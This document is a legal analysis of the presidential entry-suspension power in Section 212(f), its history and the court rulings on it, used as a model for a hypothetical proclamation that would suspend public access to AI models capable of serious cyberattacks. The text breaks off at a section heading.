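# Section 212(f) of the 1952 Immigration Act as a model for presidential power to suspend AI systems by proclamation

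## What Section 212(f) says and where presidential power comes from

Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which Congress passed in 1952, lets the President issue proclamations barring foreigners, including whole classes of them, from entering the United States. Lawyers also cite it as 8 U.S.C. 1182(f), its location in the U.S. Code. Presidents did not use the power for nearly thirty years. Every President since 1981 has used it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Suspend Entry of Aliens Under 8 U.S.C. § 1182(f)* (2024), against groups ranging from people linked to Russia's campaign against Ukraine to air travellers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court read the provision broadly in 2018, when it upheld President Trump's travel ban in *Trump v. Hawaii*.

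A power like Section 212(f) appeals to people worried about artificial intelligence because it lets one official quickly stop a whole category of activity, on a broad judgement about the national interest. Whether it could work as a model for AI depends on what the statute's words grant and on what gives a President's proclamation legal force.

### The text, phrase by phrase

One sentence of the U.S. Code grants the whole power. It opens with "Whenever the President finds", so the decision belongs to the President. A finding is the President's stated conclusion that the statute's condition is met. No agency has to recommend it, no court has to approve it, and the sentence requires no hearing or report.

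The next sentence of the same subsection lets the Attorney General suspend the entry of an airline's passengers, but only after finding that the airline broke the rules on detecting fraudulent documents. An outsider could check that finding against the airline's records. The President's finding is much harder to check, because the President need only conclude that entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States".

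Section 212(f) sets no threshold for how much harm counts as "detrimental", and "interests" covers far more than security. NAFSA, an association for international education, lists the section alongside a neighbouring power under which the Secretary of State can exclude a person if the Secretary has a "reasonable ground" for believing that their entry would have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Section 212(f) specifies neither a type of harm nor a standard of evidence. Representative Emanuel Celler asked in the 1952 House debate what "detrimental" meant, and Friman (2019), in *An “Untrammeled Right”?*, records that Francis Walter, the bill's sponsor in the House, did not reply.

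The finding may cover "any aliens" or "any class of aliens". The Act defines an alien as anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States, so the power never reaches Americans. Section 212(f) does not define "class", and Presidents have defined classes in quite different ways. Reagan suspended the entry of Cuban nationals in 1986. Obama barred people involved in "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities", one of nineteen uses of the power that *Presidential Power and American Fear* (Ordorica, 2019) counts in his eight years. In November 2021 Biden suspended the entry of aliens who had been in any of eight southern African countries during the previous fourteen days.

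The President may suspend these people's "entry". The 1952 Act defined entry as any arrival from abroad or from one of the country's outlying possessions, whether voluntary or not. In *Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services v. Mullin* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, interpreted the word to mean physically coming into the country.

A suspension under Section 212(f) lasts "for such period as he shall deem necessary". The travel ban that took effect on 1 January 2026 has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025) explains that the Secretary of State must advise every 180 days on whether to keep the ban. That duty comes from the proclamation, and Section 212(f) requires no review.

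Finally, the President may stop entry altogether or impose "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate". The 2026 ban does both. For 19 countries, it bars both immigrants and temporary visitors. For 20 others, it bars immigrants and, with one exception, tourists and students. Permanent residents and athletes travelling to the World Cup or the Olympics are exempt.

Carrying out such an order has usually been simple because the government already runs the visa process. The American Immigration Council (2025) describes the typical case, in which a foreigner applies for a visa at an American consulate and the consular officer refuses it.

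### From wartime control to permanent power

Much of this language is older than the 1952 Act and was first used under tighter conditions. In May 1918 Congress allowed the President to restrict travel into and out of the country, but only while the United States was at war and only if he found that "the public safety" required it. Wilson (1918), in *Proclamation 1473*, made that finding in August and barred aliens from entering or leaving unless they could show "reasonable necessity". Anyone who wilfully violated the Act, or a proclamation under it, risked a fine of up to $10,000 and twenty years in prison.

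Congress loosened both conditions in June 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War. The amended law also applied during the national emergency that President Roosevelt had proclaimed that May and, for aliens, whenever two or more other countries were at war with each other. Congress also replaced "public safety" with "the interests of the United States". One senator complained of a drift towards "government by Executive decree". Another passed on the State Department's assurance that the President would use the power only to "suppress subversive activities". Roosevelt (1941) used the new law in *Proclamation 2523* that November, about three weeks before Pearl Harbor. The controls continued for years after the war, and Truman was still amending the proclamation in August 1949.

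The Immigration and Nationality Act, often called the McCarran-Walter Act, then made a power over entry permanent. Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada first proposed the provision in 1950, a few months after news of the first Soviet atomic test. It was Section 212(e) until Congress renumbered it in 1961. Ordorica links the provision to the period's fear of Communist infiltration. According to Friman, McCarran's subcommittee borrowed from the 1918 law and from a 1917 clause on protecting labour conditions, and wanted to close what it saw as loopholes that let in displaced persons and Communist officials.

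The new provision required neither a war nor an emergency. Opponents in the House proposed an amendment to restore that condition, but it failed. A defender of the broad wording argued that an epidemic might break out abroad and that Congress could not act in time. Critics replied that a President could use the same words to end immigration entirely. Section 215 of the same Act, which carried forward the 1918 travel controls, still required a war or emergency, so the drafters knew how to write such a condition. They also set no end date for the power in Section 212(f). Ordorica contrasts this with the Alien Friends Act of 1798, which gave President John Adams a sweeping power to deport foreigners but set a date for it to lapse.

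Truman vetoed the bill in June 1952, mainly because it kept quotas based on national origin. The veto message did not mention the entry power. Congress overrode the veto.

### Why a proclamation needs a source of law

A proclamation is a formal public order of the President. Many are ceremonial and have no binding effect. A proclamation binds private people only if a statute or the Constitution gives it that force. Roosevelt's 1941 proclamation shows how Presidents usually invoke that authority. He named the statute, cited the emergency and the foreign war it required, declared the finding, and then set out rules. Congress had set the prison penalty for breaking them. Whether the document is called a proclamation or an executive order matters less. Trump issued the first two versions of the 2017 travel ban as executive orders and the third as a proclamation, and Ordorica finds no clear reason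 for the switch.

In April 1952, while the House was debating the entry power, Truman tested how far a President could go without a statute. American troops were fighting in Korea and steelworkers were about to strike, so he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the country's steel mills and keep them running. Friman notes that Representative Hoffman brought up the seizure during the debate on the immigration bill.

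The mill owners sued, arguing that the order amounted to lawmaking, which is Congress's job. The government answered that the President had found the seizure necessary to avert a national catastrophe, and that his powers as chief executive and commander in chief were enough to authorise it. The Supreme Court ruled for the owners by six votes to three on 2 June 1952, according to Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Congress had considered granting a seizure power in 1947, while writing a law on labour disputes, and had refused.

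In the steel case, Truman made a grave finding, but it could not support his order because no statute gave it legal effect. Section 212(f) does give a president's finding legal effect, so a few lines about the national interest can bar the citizens of a whole country from entering.

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Open Casebook, a library of free law-school readings, prints the passage in which Jackson sorts presidential action into three categories:

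- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is then "at its maximum", since it combines the President's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President must rely on independent constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where authority may be shared or uncertain.
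- The action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", because only the President's own constitutional powers remain, minus whatever the Constitution gives Congress over the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. An entry ban that stays within Section 212(f) belongs in the first.

Even when a president can point to a statute, two doctrines limit the power it can supply. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorisation from Congress before they read a statute to grant power of vast economic or political significance. Vague wording in an old law is usually not enough. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, when it rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal.

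The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its lawmaking power. Under a test from 1928, a statute passes if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who applies it. The test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Ordorica suggests that Section 212(f) could still be vulnerable if courts held that the required finding does not restrain the President at all.

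### A test order for AI

The AI models discussed here are software whose behaviour depends on weights, numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so which models qualify changes as developers release better ones. Few companies can afford the enormous computing power needed to train one.

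Most people who use such a model never have a copy of it. They have model access, which means they send requests over the internet and the provider's computers run the model and return answers. The provider can close an account or withdraw the model from everyone in an afternoon. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

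A government that wants to halt the use of a model can therefore easily direct its order at the company that serves it. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. A general halt would go much further, and this report uses an imagined proclamation, called the test order, to help show how much further.

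Suppose a President finds public use of certain AI models detrimental to the interests of the United States and issues a proclamation. It suspends all public access in the United States to any AI model that can carry out serious cyberattacks without skilled human help, for as long as the President thinks necessary. The proclamation names no company and sets no test for deciding which models qualify.

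No President has issued such an order. The test order's wording follows Section 212(f) closely, with a finding by one person, an undefined class and no end date, but its targets are very different. Section 212(f) applies to foreigners seeking to enter the country, and government officers can enforce it by withholding a visa. The test order would apply to products already in use inside the country. It would require private companies, many of them American, to stop serving their customers, most of whom would be citizens. Legal scholars do not appear to have published any long comparison of the two powers, so the parallel has to rest on statutes, court rulings and commentary written for other purposes.

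After *Youngstown*, whether a President could issue the test order today depends mainly on whether an existing statute grants the power, since a finding of danger cannot replace statutory authority. If no statute does and Congress passed one authorising the order, the President would start from Jackson's strongest category. The companies and their users could still argue that Congress had delegated too much, or that the Constitution protects them in ways it does not protect a foreigner applying for a visa.

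## The case for a broad power: why courts deferred to entry bans

When the travel ban reached the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the government's lawyers argued first that judges should not review it at all. They said that foreigners have no right to enter the United States and that keeping them out is a basic act of sovereignty that belongs to Congress and the President. The Court did not go quite that far, but its opinion relied on many of the same precedents, some of them older than Section 212(f).

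### Admission as a political decision

The government's leading precedent, the Supreme Court's *Knauff v. Shaughnessy* (1950), concerned a German-born woman who had gone to England as a refugee in 1939. She served with the Royal Air Force and later worked for the American War Department in Germany, where she married a US Army veteran. When she tried to enter the United States in 1948, officials held her at Ellis Island. The Attorney General then ordered her excluded without a hearing. He said he had confidential information that her admission would harm the country's interests, and that revealing it would endanger public security.

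He was using the 1941 law and Roosevelt's proclamation under it, and the Court upheld his order by four votes to three. Justice Sherman Minton wrote that admission is a privilege, so a foreigner refused entry is owed only the procedure Congress provides, and that no court could review a decision to exclude someone unless a law expressly allowed it. Minton also rejected the complaint that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. He thought the power to exclude foreigners belonged partly to the President because it was an aspect of foreign affairs, so Congress could authorise its use "in broad terms".

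Justice Jackson dissented, two years before he wrote his opinion in the steel case. He accepted that Congress could let officials turn back any class of foreigners, but he wanted much more explicit language before he would let an official break up an American's family on secret evidence. He said such secrecy gave cover to "the malevolent, the misinformed, the meddlesome, and the corrupt".

Harrington (2019), in *The Power of Congress and the Executive to Exclude Aliens*, traces the rule to an 1889 decision that upheld a law against Chinese labourers. In the early cases, judges declined to review exclusions because Congress had made the officials' decisions final, but after *Knauff* they declined unless Congress had authorized review. Many scholars have criticized this line of cases for its racist origins and lack of a coherent rationale, but the Court has kept it. Minton's opinion is less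 secure on whether the President has any constitutional power to exclude foreigners without a statute, which, according to Harrington, the Court's cases leave open.

In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), Americans claimed that an exclusion violated their own rights. Ernest Mandel, a Belgian journalist and self-described "revolutionary Marxist", was invited to speak at a conference at Stanford University. The law excluded him because of his politics, and the Attorney General refused to grant a waiver. Professors who wanted to hear him sued under the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as speech. The Supreme Court agreed that the exclusion affected that right, but ruled against them 6–3. It held that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for keeping someone out, one that is lawful as stated and given in good faith, judges will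 not look behind it or weigh it against the citizens' interests.

Neither case depended on Section 212(f). The Supreme Court addressed it more directly in *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993). The President had ordered the Coast Guard to stop boats outside American territorial waters that were carrying Haitians to the United States, and to return the passengers without first checking whether they were refugees. Groups representing the Haitians argued that this violated the law against returning refugees to persecution. The Court held that the law did not apply on the high seas. It also remarked that Section 212(f) gave the President "ample power" to keep migrants out, even by naval blockade, and that the wisdom of his method was irrelevant to the scope of that power. The decision did not depend on this brief remark, but government lawyers could quote it in later disputes.

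### Three bans and a worldwide review

President Trump signed the first travel ban a week after taking office in January 2017. It suspended entry from seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days while officials reviewed how well foreign governments shared information about their citizens. A federal court in Washington State blocked it within days, and an appeals court refused to lift the order.

Trump replaced it in March with an order that dropped Iraq from the list and allowed case-by-case waivers. Courts in Maryland and Hawaii blocked that version too. In June the Supreme Court let it take effect, except against people with a genuine connection to a person or organisation in the United States. It expired before the justices could rule on it.

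The third version, issued on 24 September 2017, had no end date and rested on a much fuller record. The Department of Homeland Security had drawn up a baseline for every foreign government with the State Department and intelligence agencies. They asked whether each country issued electronic passports and reported lost ones, whether it shared criminal and terrorist records, and whether it was a terrorist haven or refused to take back its deported citizens. Sixteen countries fell short and another 31 were at risk of doing so. After 50 days of diplomacy, the department still considered eight deficient.

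It recommended restrictions on seven of them, sparing Iraq because of its close cooperation with the United States, and added Somalia because of the terrorist presence there. The terms ranged from a near-total ban on entry by Syrians and North Koreans to restrictions on only certain Venezuelan officials and their families. Permanent residents were exempt, others could apply for waivers, and officials had to reconsider the restrictions every 180 days. Trump lifted the restrictions on Chad after the first review.

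Hawaii sued, along with a Muslim association and three people whose relatives were trying to come from Iran, Syria and Yemen. They won in the lower courts. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit read Section 212(f) as a power to suspend entry temporarily, in emergencies that Congress could not handle itself.

### What the statute requires

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four on 26 June 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Hawaii* page. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that the Court could hear the statutory claims, then rejected them.

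Section 212(f), Roberts wrote, "exudes deference to the President in every clause". It requires only that the President find that the entry of the people he bars would be detrimental to the country's interests, and Trump had done so. The challengers argued that his finding was unpersuasive, since nationality alone does not make anyone dangerous. Roberts doubted that the President had to explain himself in enough detail for a court to judge. Even if the President did have to, the twelve-page proclamation was enough, because it was more detailed than any earlier order under the section. In 1996, Clinton had used one sentence to explain why he was barring members of Sudan's government and armed forces.

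Roberts rejected the remaining limits. To "suspend" entry usually means to stop it for a while, but the President need not set an end date in advance, and none of the 43 earlier orders had specified one. A nationality counts as a "class", and the class need not be narrow, because the President may suspend the entry of "all aliens". Because Congress had removed the wartime and emergency conditions in 1952, the Court would not restore them.

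On this reading a President could probably meet the statute's condition with a sentence or two. The majority did not have to decide that, because it had a worldwide review before it, which it cited repeatedly. But its comparison with Clinton's order suggests that it saw the proclamation's long explanation as more than the law required.

The challengers also argued that the ban overrode other parts of the Immigration and Nationality Act, in which Congress had already decided how to handle unreliable foreign records. The Act made each applicant prove admissibility, and it rewarded cooperative countries by letting their citizens visit without a visa. Roberts was willing to assume that Section 212(f) "does not allow the President to expressly override particular provisions" of the Act, but he found no conflict. He reasoned that individual screening works only if consular officers have reliable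 information, and the ban addressed the lack of it. The visa waiver scheme covered 38 countries and left open what to do about the rest.

A provision that forbids discrimination by nationality "in the issuance of an immigrant visa" was harder for the government. Roberts answered that Section 212 first determines who is admissible, and the nondiscrimination rule then governs how officials issue visas to those people. He pointed to Reagan's suspension of immigration from Cuba, and warned that the challengers' reading would stop a President from closing the border to one country even on the brink of war. The distinction makes little difference to a family refused a visa because of their nationality, but it allowed the majority to uphold the entry ban without saying that a proclamation can override a statute.

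### The religious discrimination claim

The First Amendment forbids the government to favour or disfavour a religion. In December 2015, as a candidate, Trump called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". One of his campaign advisers later said Trump had asked him how to do it legally. The challengers argued that the security rationale was a pretext.

In an ordinary case about religion, judges can ask whether a reasonable observer would see an official act as hostile to a faith. Roberts refused to apply that test to the entry of foreigners. Under *Mandel*, he wrote, the Court could have stopped at the proclamation's text, which did not mention religion. But the government's lawyers had accepted that the judges might look further, so he assumed that rational basis review applied. A policy survives that review if it is plausibly related to a legitimate aim,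 even if there is evidence of a bad motive, as long as a lawful motive could reasonably explain it. Roberts noted that the Court "hardly ever" strikes down a policy under this test.

The Court upheld the ban. Five of the seven countries still on the list had Muslim majorities, but Roberts noted that those five held only 8 per cent of the world's Muslims and that Congress or earlier administrations had already identified them as security risks. He also counted the agency review, the waivers and the removal of three Muslim-majority countries since January 2017 in the government's favour. He expressed no view on whether the policy was wise.

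Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, doubted that the waiver process was genuine. The State Department had approved waivers for two of 6,555 eligible applicants in the first month. The government said the total had risen to 430 after four months, which Breyer still thought tiny. In another case, a consular official had said under oath that the process was "window dressing". Breyer conceded that no trial court had tested this evidence and wanted to send the case back so that one could, but he would have set the ban aside if forced to decide at once.

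Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, reviewed Trump's statements and concluded that any reasonable observer would see hostility to Muslims behind the ban. She also criticized the government's review of vetting practices around the world, which the majority had found persuasive. The government had refused to publish the review, and its final report was 17 pages long. Roberts replied, fairly, that length is a poor guide to substance. But Sotomayor had also objected that the majority gave weight to a document the public could not read, and he answered only that some internal papers are legally protected from disclosure.

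The dissents in Trump v. Hawaii did little to weaken the broad reading of Section 212(f). Breyer argued that religious bias would violate the statute as well as the Constitution, and Sotomayor did not decide the statutory claims. Neither argued at length that a ban this broad would exceed the President's power if it were honestly motivated.

### Three sources of deference

The majority deferred because of the statute's wording, because the subject was foreign affairs and security, and because foreigners abroad have weak constitutional claims. The opinion often relies on two of these reasons at once, but they are separate, and only some of them might apply to a power over AI.

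Congress could reuse the wording of Section 212(f) on almost any subject. To show how little such language leaves for a court to review, Roberts cited *Webster v. Doe*, a 1988 case about a dismissed employee of the Central Intelligence Agency. The statute in that case let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever he "shall deem" it advisable in the interests of the United States. The Court held that this gave judges no standard to apply, though it let the employee's constitutional claims proceed. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate opinion in the travel ban case, cited *Webster* for the view that Section 212(f) contains no limits that a court can enforce. Wording of this kind can shield a President's finding from challenges to its correctness, but only when Congress has put it in a statute that the President can use.

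Courts defer on security because they believe judges are poorly placed to predict threats. Roberts took much of this reasoning from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which Americans wanted to give training and advice to foreign groups that the government had listed as terrorist. The Court held that officials acting to prevent harm need not "conclusively link all of the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to their conclusions. It applied this principle to citizens inside the country, not just to people at the border, which would help lawyers defending the test order, the imagined proclamation against AI models capable of serious cyberattacks. But the principle covers the government's view of the facts, and Roberts wrote that the Court does not defer on what the First Amendment means.

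Of the three reasons for deference, the weak legal position of foreigners abroad is the hardest to apply outside immigration. Harrington notes that the Court has upheld or approved exclusion laws based on ethnicity, sex and political belief, which courts would almost always strike down in other fields. Citizens can sue when an exclusion burdens their own rights, but he says the test is so deferential that it "all but" rules out success. Permanent residents returning from a trip do better and can generally insist on a fair hearing.

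Roberts relied on this difference when Sotomayor compared his ruling to *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 decision that upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. He declared *Korematsu* wrong and said forcing citizens into camps because of their race had nothing in common with denying some foreigners "the privilege of admission". An American company ordered to stop serving its American customers would not be asking for such a privilege.

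### The power in use since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered another search for countries with poor vetting information. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Proclamation of June 4, 2025* (2025) describes the ban that followed, which took effect on 9 June. In December Trump roughly doubled the number of countries covered, effective 1 January 2026.

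| | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 12 countries, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Iran and Somalia | 19 countries, with Syria, Mali and South Sudan among the additions, plus holders of Palestinian Authority travel documents |
| Partial ban | 7 countries, including Cuba and Venezuela | 20 countries, with Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania among the additions |
| Spouses, young children and parents of US citizens | Exempt with clear proof of identity and relationship | No general exemption |
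| Reports to the President | After 90 days, then every 180 | Every 180 days |

Neither proclamation applied to people who already held valid visas. The December one ended the exemptions for adopted children and for Afghans with special immigrant visas, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials can still make exceptions in the national interest, but in a June 2025 cable recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the State Department told staff to do so "rarely".

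*Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (Federal Register, 2025) is closely modelled on the order that the Supreme Court upheld in 2018. Trump opens by recalling that decision. He cites a review by several departments, lists the officials he consulted, and says he tailored the restrictions to each country to encourage cooperation. Nearly three pages of reasons come before the one-sentence formal finding. Some describe a country without naming it, such as one where hospitals have no system for reporting births and another where the government fully controls only 40 per cent of its territory. A later part gives specific grounds for each country with new restrictions, most often the share of visitors who overstay their visas. Antigua and Barbuda and Dominica are on the list because they sell citizenship, which could let someone from a banned country apply under a second passport.

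Trump justified dropping the family exemption by saying that relatives can be "unique vectors" for fraud, crime and terrorism. The Supreme Court majority in 2018 had counted the earlier ban's exceptions in its favour, so cutting them back gives opponents an argument, though probably a weak one, since Section 212(f) does not require exceptions.

Airlines help consular officers enforce the bans because an airline risks a fine for each barred passenger it brings. Court challenges have had mixed results. In *Thein v. Trump*, 102 people from five countries sued over visas they had a chance to receive through an annual lottery. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled against those whom consular officers had already refused, because courts do not normally review such refusals. She ruled for those still waiting, ordering the State Department to decide their cases by the end of September and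 not to refuse them because of the proclamation. The following January she dismissed the rest of the case. Most of it was moot because the visas had expired, and she held that *Trump v. Hawaii* ruled out the claim that Congress had delegated too much power.

As of early February 2026, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project listed the June policy as final and in litigation, and had recorded no decision striking down the proclamation. By then the government was also applying the list of countries to people who had already entered. In December 2025 the agency that handles immigration applications paused green card, citizenship and other cases for nationals of the 19 countries on the June list, and in January it extended the pause to the countries added in December. A group of 197 immigrants argued in court that Section 212(f) gives the President no authority over the applications of people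 already in the United States.

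## The case for a limited power: where courts stopped Section 212(f)

The 197 immigrants who challenged the pause on their applications relied on a limit that courts had already begun to enforce. On this view, Section 212(f) lets the President choose almost freely which foreigners may enter, but gives him very little other power. He cannot use it to rewrite the rules for people already in the country, or to make policy for the Americans who hire or teach foreigners. Judges of different outlooks have accepted the limit for people already here, but have split over the orders that affect Americans. Those orders are the closest Presidents have come to the test order for AI.

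### The "invasion" proclamation

On 20 January 2025, Trump declared that an invasion was under way at the southern border. His Proclamation 10888 suspended the entry of people who crossed that border outside official posts, and of anyone arriving elsewhere without adequate medical and criminal records. He also barred these people from "invoking provisions of the INA that would permit their continued presence", as quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *On Asylum, the Legislature Needs to Legislate*. The INA is the Immigration and Nationality Act, and he chiefly meant its provision for asylum, which lets people who fear persecution at home stay and work in the United States. The bar would last until he found that the invasion had ended.

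Officials put this into effect through emails, a memorandum and training materials. Border officers stopped asking migrants whether they were afraid to go home. A migrant who expressed fear without being asked got one interview, without a lawyer, and had to show that they would more likely than not be tortured. The interviewer did not consider persecution short of torture, and no immigration judge reviewed the result.

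Thirteen migrants and three organisations sued over the summary removals and the loss of asylum, but did not challenge the suspension of entry. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them on 24 April 2026 in *RAICES v. Mullin*.

Judge Michelle Childs, writing for the majority, treated entry and removal as separate subjects. Section 212(f) mentions only entry, and Congress placed it in the part of the Act that deals with admission. The removal rules are in another part, where Congress called the ordinary hearing the "sole and exclusive procedure" unless the Act specifies another. The Act does provide a faster process, mainly for people without valid papers, but even they may ask for asylum. Childs noted that presidents had used Section 212(f) at least 90 times in four decades, but never to expand the power to remove people. She cited *West Virginia v. EPA* for the principle that when officials have never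 claimed a power, Congress may never have granted it.

The government replied that a power to keep people out would be "toothless" if those who ignored the ban could then stay and use the ordinary procedures. Childs answered that the removal laws already enforce the ban. The government also relied on a 2022 pandemic case, in which the same court had let officials expel migrants under a public health law that allows them to stop the "introduction" of people who might carry disease. Childs reasoned that a power over introduction, unlike a power over entry, has to extend to people already inside the country, because a carrier keeps introducing a disease to new places after crossing the border.

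The government had a better argument about asylum. The Act says that officials "may grant" asylum, so they can refuse it even to someone who qualifies. The government argued that nobody gains from applying if the President has decided to refuse everyone. Childs held that the Act gives almost anyone physically present in the country a right to apply, however they arrived, and that officials must decide each case individually. She added that even if a blanket refusal were possible, the government would have to adopt it by regulation, after public notice and comment.

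Judge Justin Walker dissented on asylum. He compared a doomed application to a frivolous appeal, which nobody has a right to bring. He also thought the trial judge's order protected too many people who had not yet suffered any harm. But he agreed that officials may not send people to countries where they would face persecution, because a separate provision forbids it. He also doubted that Section 212(f) includes a power to expel. He would instead find that power in the Constitution and let the President use it until Congress restricts it, as Congress had done here. The government had disclaimed any such inherent power.

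In Arthur (2026), *D.C. Circuit Shoots Down Trump Border Asylum Ban*, Andrew Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, called the outcome "likely inevitable", partly because of the court's partisan makeup. He predicted that the Supreme Court would make the real decision. Politics may help explain why the judges split over asylum, but it poorly explains the ruling on removal. In August 2025, another panel had considered the government's request to suspend the trial judge's order during the appeal. Two of its three judges thought the government would probably succeed on the asylum ban, though one called it a close question. All three thought the government would probably fail to show that Section 212(f) authorises new removal procedures. Five judges, including two Trump appointees, have considered that claim across the two panels, and none has accepted it.

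### The Supreme Court takes the case

The government asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its *Petition for Rehearing en Banc* (2026) presented the bar on asylum as a way to "effectuate" the suspension of entry, and so as part of the same power. The court refused on 23 July. The government petitioned the Supreme Court on 24 August, according to the docket for *Mullin v. Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services* (2026), No. 26-239.

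The Supreme Court agreed on 13 November to hear the case. The justices will consider whether the proclamation is lawful and whether the trial judge could protect all affected asylum seekers or only those who sued (Macagnone, 2026, *Trump's 'invasion' asylum ban to face justices*). Whitehurst (2026), in *Supreme Court will consider Trump's executive order suspending asylum access*, expects argument in the spring and a ruling by the end of June 2027. The proclamation remains in force until then, so the D.C. Circuit's decision has so far changed little at the border.

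In its petition, the government calls asylum a "purely discretionary benefit" and says the lower court preferred "empty procedures over substance". Solicitor General D. John Sauer also wrote that encounters at the border had fallen by 93 per cent since the proclamation. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the challengers, answers that crossings were already falling before Trump took office, and that he cannot "invent by fiat" a new removal system. Even if the proclamation caused the whole decline, its effectiveness would not make it lawful. Truman needed a statute to seize the steel mills even though he thought the seizure was necessary.

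The government could win without enlarging Section 212(f). The justices could accept Walker's argument, which rests on the discretion Congress wrote into the asylum law, and leave the entry power as the D.C. Circuit described it. The consequences would be much wider if they held that the power to suspend entry includes whatever is needed to make the suspension effective.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that officials may turn asylum seekers back before they cross the border. *Supreme Court Allows Metering at U.S. Southern Border* (2026), a summary by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, explains that someone standing in Mexico has not yet arrived in the United States and so has no right under the Act to apply. Because this reasoning depends on which side of the border a person is on, it helps the government outside the border but gives people who have crossed a stronger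 claim to the Act's protections.

### Health insurance and work visas

*RAICES* is less useful against an order that keeps foreigners out to serve a domestic policy. Childs listed one such order, on health insurance, among the ordinary uses of Section 212(f) because it only restricted entry. Its challengers had a different objection, that the President was using a border power to solve a domestic problem.

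Trump issued that proclamation in October 2019. It barred immigrants who could not show that they would have approved health insurance within 30 days of arriving, or enough money to pay their foreseeable medical costs. He argued that hospitals pass the cost of treating uninsured people on to taxpayers and other patients. A federal judge in Oregon blocked the proclamation, and in May 2020, in *Doe v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to keep it blocked during the appeal.

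The majority saw a purely domestic spending problem and no security or foreign policy reason for courts to defer. It also found that Trump was probably overriding rules Congress had written. Under the Act, officials deciding whether an immigrant is likely to depend on public support must weigh age, health, family, finances and skills together. The proclamation made a lack of insurance decisive on its own. Congress had also offered many lawful immigrants subsidised insurance, which Trump refused to accept as coverage.

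The government answered that Section 212(f) refers to the country's "interests" without excluding domestic ones. A different panel of the same court largely agreed on 31 December 2020, again by two votes to one, and reversed the Oregon judge. But President Biden revoked the proclamation in May 2021, and the court then vacated the December decision as moot, so it has no force as precedent. The challengers' win was only a preliminary ruling.

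The dispute over work visas also ended inconclusively. In June 2020, citing unemployment during the pandemic, Trump suspended entry until the end of the year for several groups of temporary workers, including seasonal staff, employees transferring within a company and skilled workers on H-1B visas. Business groups sued in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Department of Homeland Security*, and Judge Jeffrey White, in California, blocked the order for their members that October.

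White held that Congress had not given the President unlimited power over domestic employment policy, and warned that a power without some domestic limit would be "monarchical". He also found the order poorly suited to the problem because the pandemic had not caused the same unemployment in the computing jobs that many H-1B workers fill. A month earlier, in *Gomez v. Trump*, Judge Amit Mehta in Washington had refused to separate domestic from foreign interests and found the same restrictions probably lawful. The work visa order expired at the end of March 2021.

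Mehta had the better argument on the statute's wording. The drafters borrowed partly from the 1917 clause on labour conditions, so it would be odd if a President could not use Section 212(f) to protect American jobs. The challengers' stronger argument was that Trump had replaced detailed rules that Congress wrote. Chief Justice Roberts was willing to assume such a limit in *Trump v. Hawaii*, although he found no conflict in that case.

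### Harvard's foreign students

The proclamation of 4 June 2025 targeted a single American institution, Harvard, where about a quarter of students came from abroad. In May the Department of Homeland Security had tried to revoke the university's permission to enrol them, and Judge Allison Burroughs, in Boston, had blocked the attempt within a day. Trump then used Section 212(f) to suspend, for six months unless he extended it, the entry of foreigners coming to study at Harvard. He also told the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of students already there.

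Trump cited security, saying that Harvard had handed over too little information about misconduct by its foreign students and criticising its ties to China. The government's lawyers argued that students bound for Harvard were a class of aliens like any other, and asked for the deference that the Supreme Court had shown in the travel ban case. The visa system gave their argument some support, because a student visa already depends on admission to a particular approved school.

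Burroughs blocked the order the next day and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 23 June. She found that Trump had probably exceeded his power under the statute and had probably retaliated against the university for its speech. The same students could still enter the country if they enrolled elsewhere, so it is hard to see how their arrival itself could be detrimental to the United States. Trump's real complaint was about how Harvard behaved. The government appealed.

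A judge can assess this objection from the order itself, by checking whether the people it excludes could still enter by dealing with a different American. The objection in the work visa case requires a judge to decide which national interests count as domestic.

### A price on skilled workers

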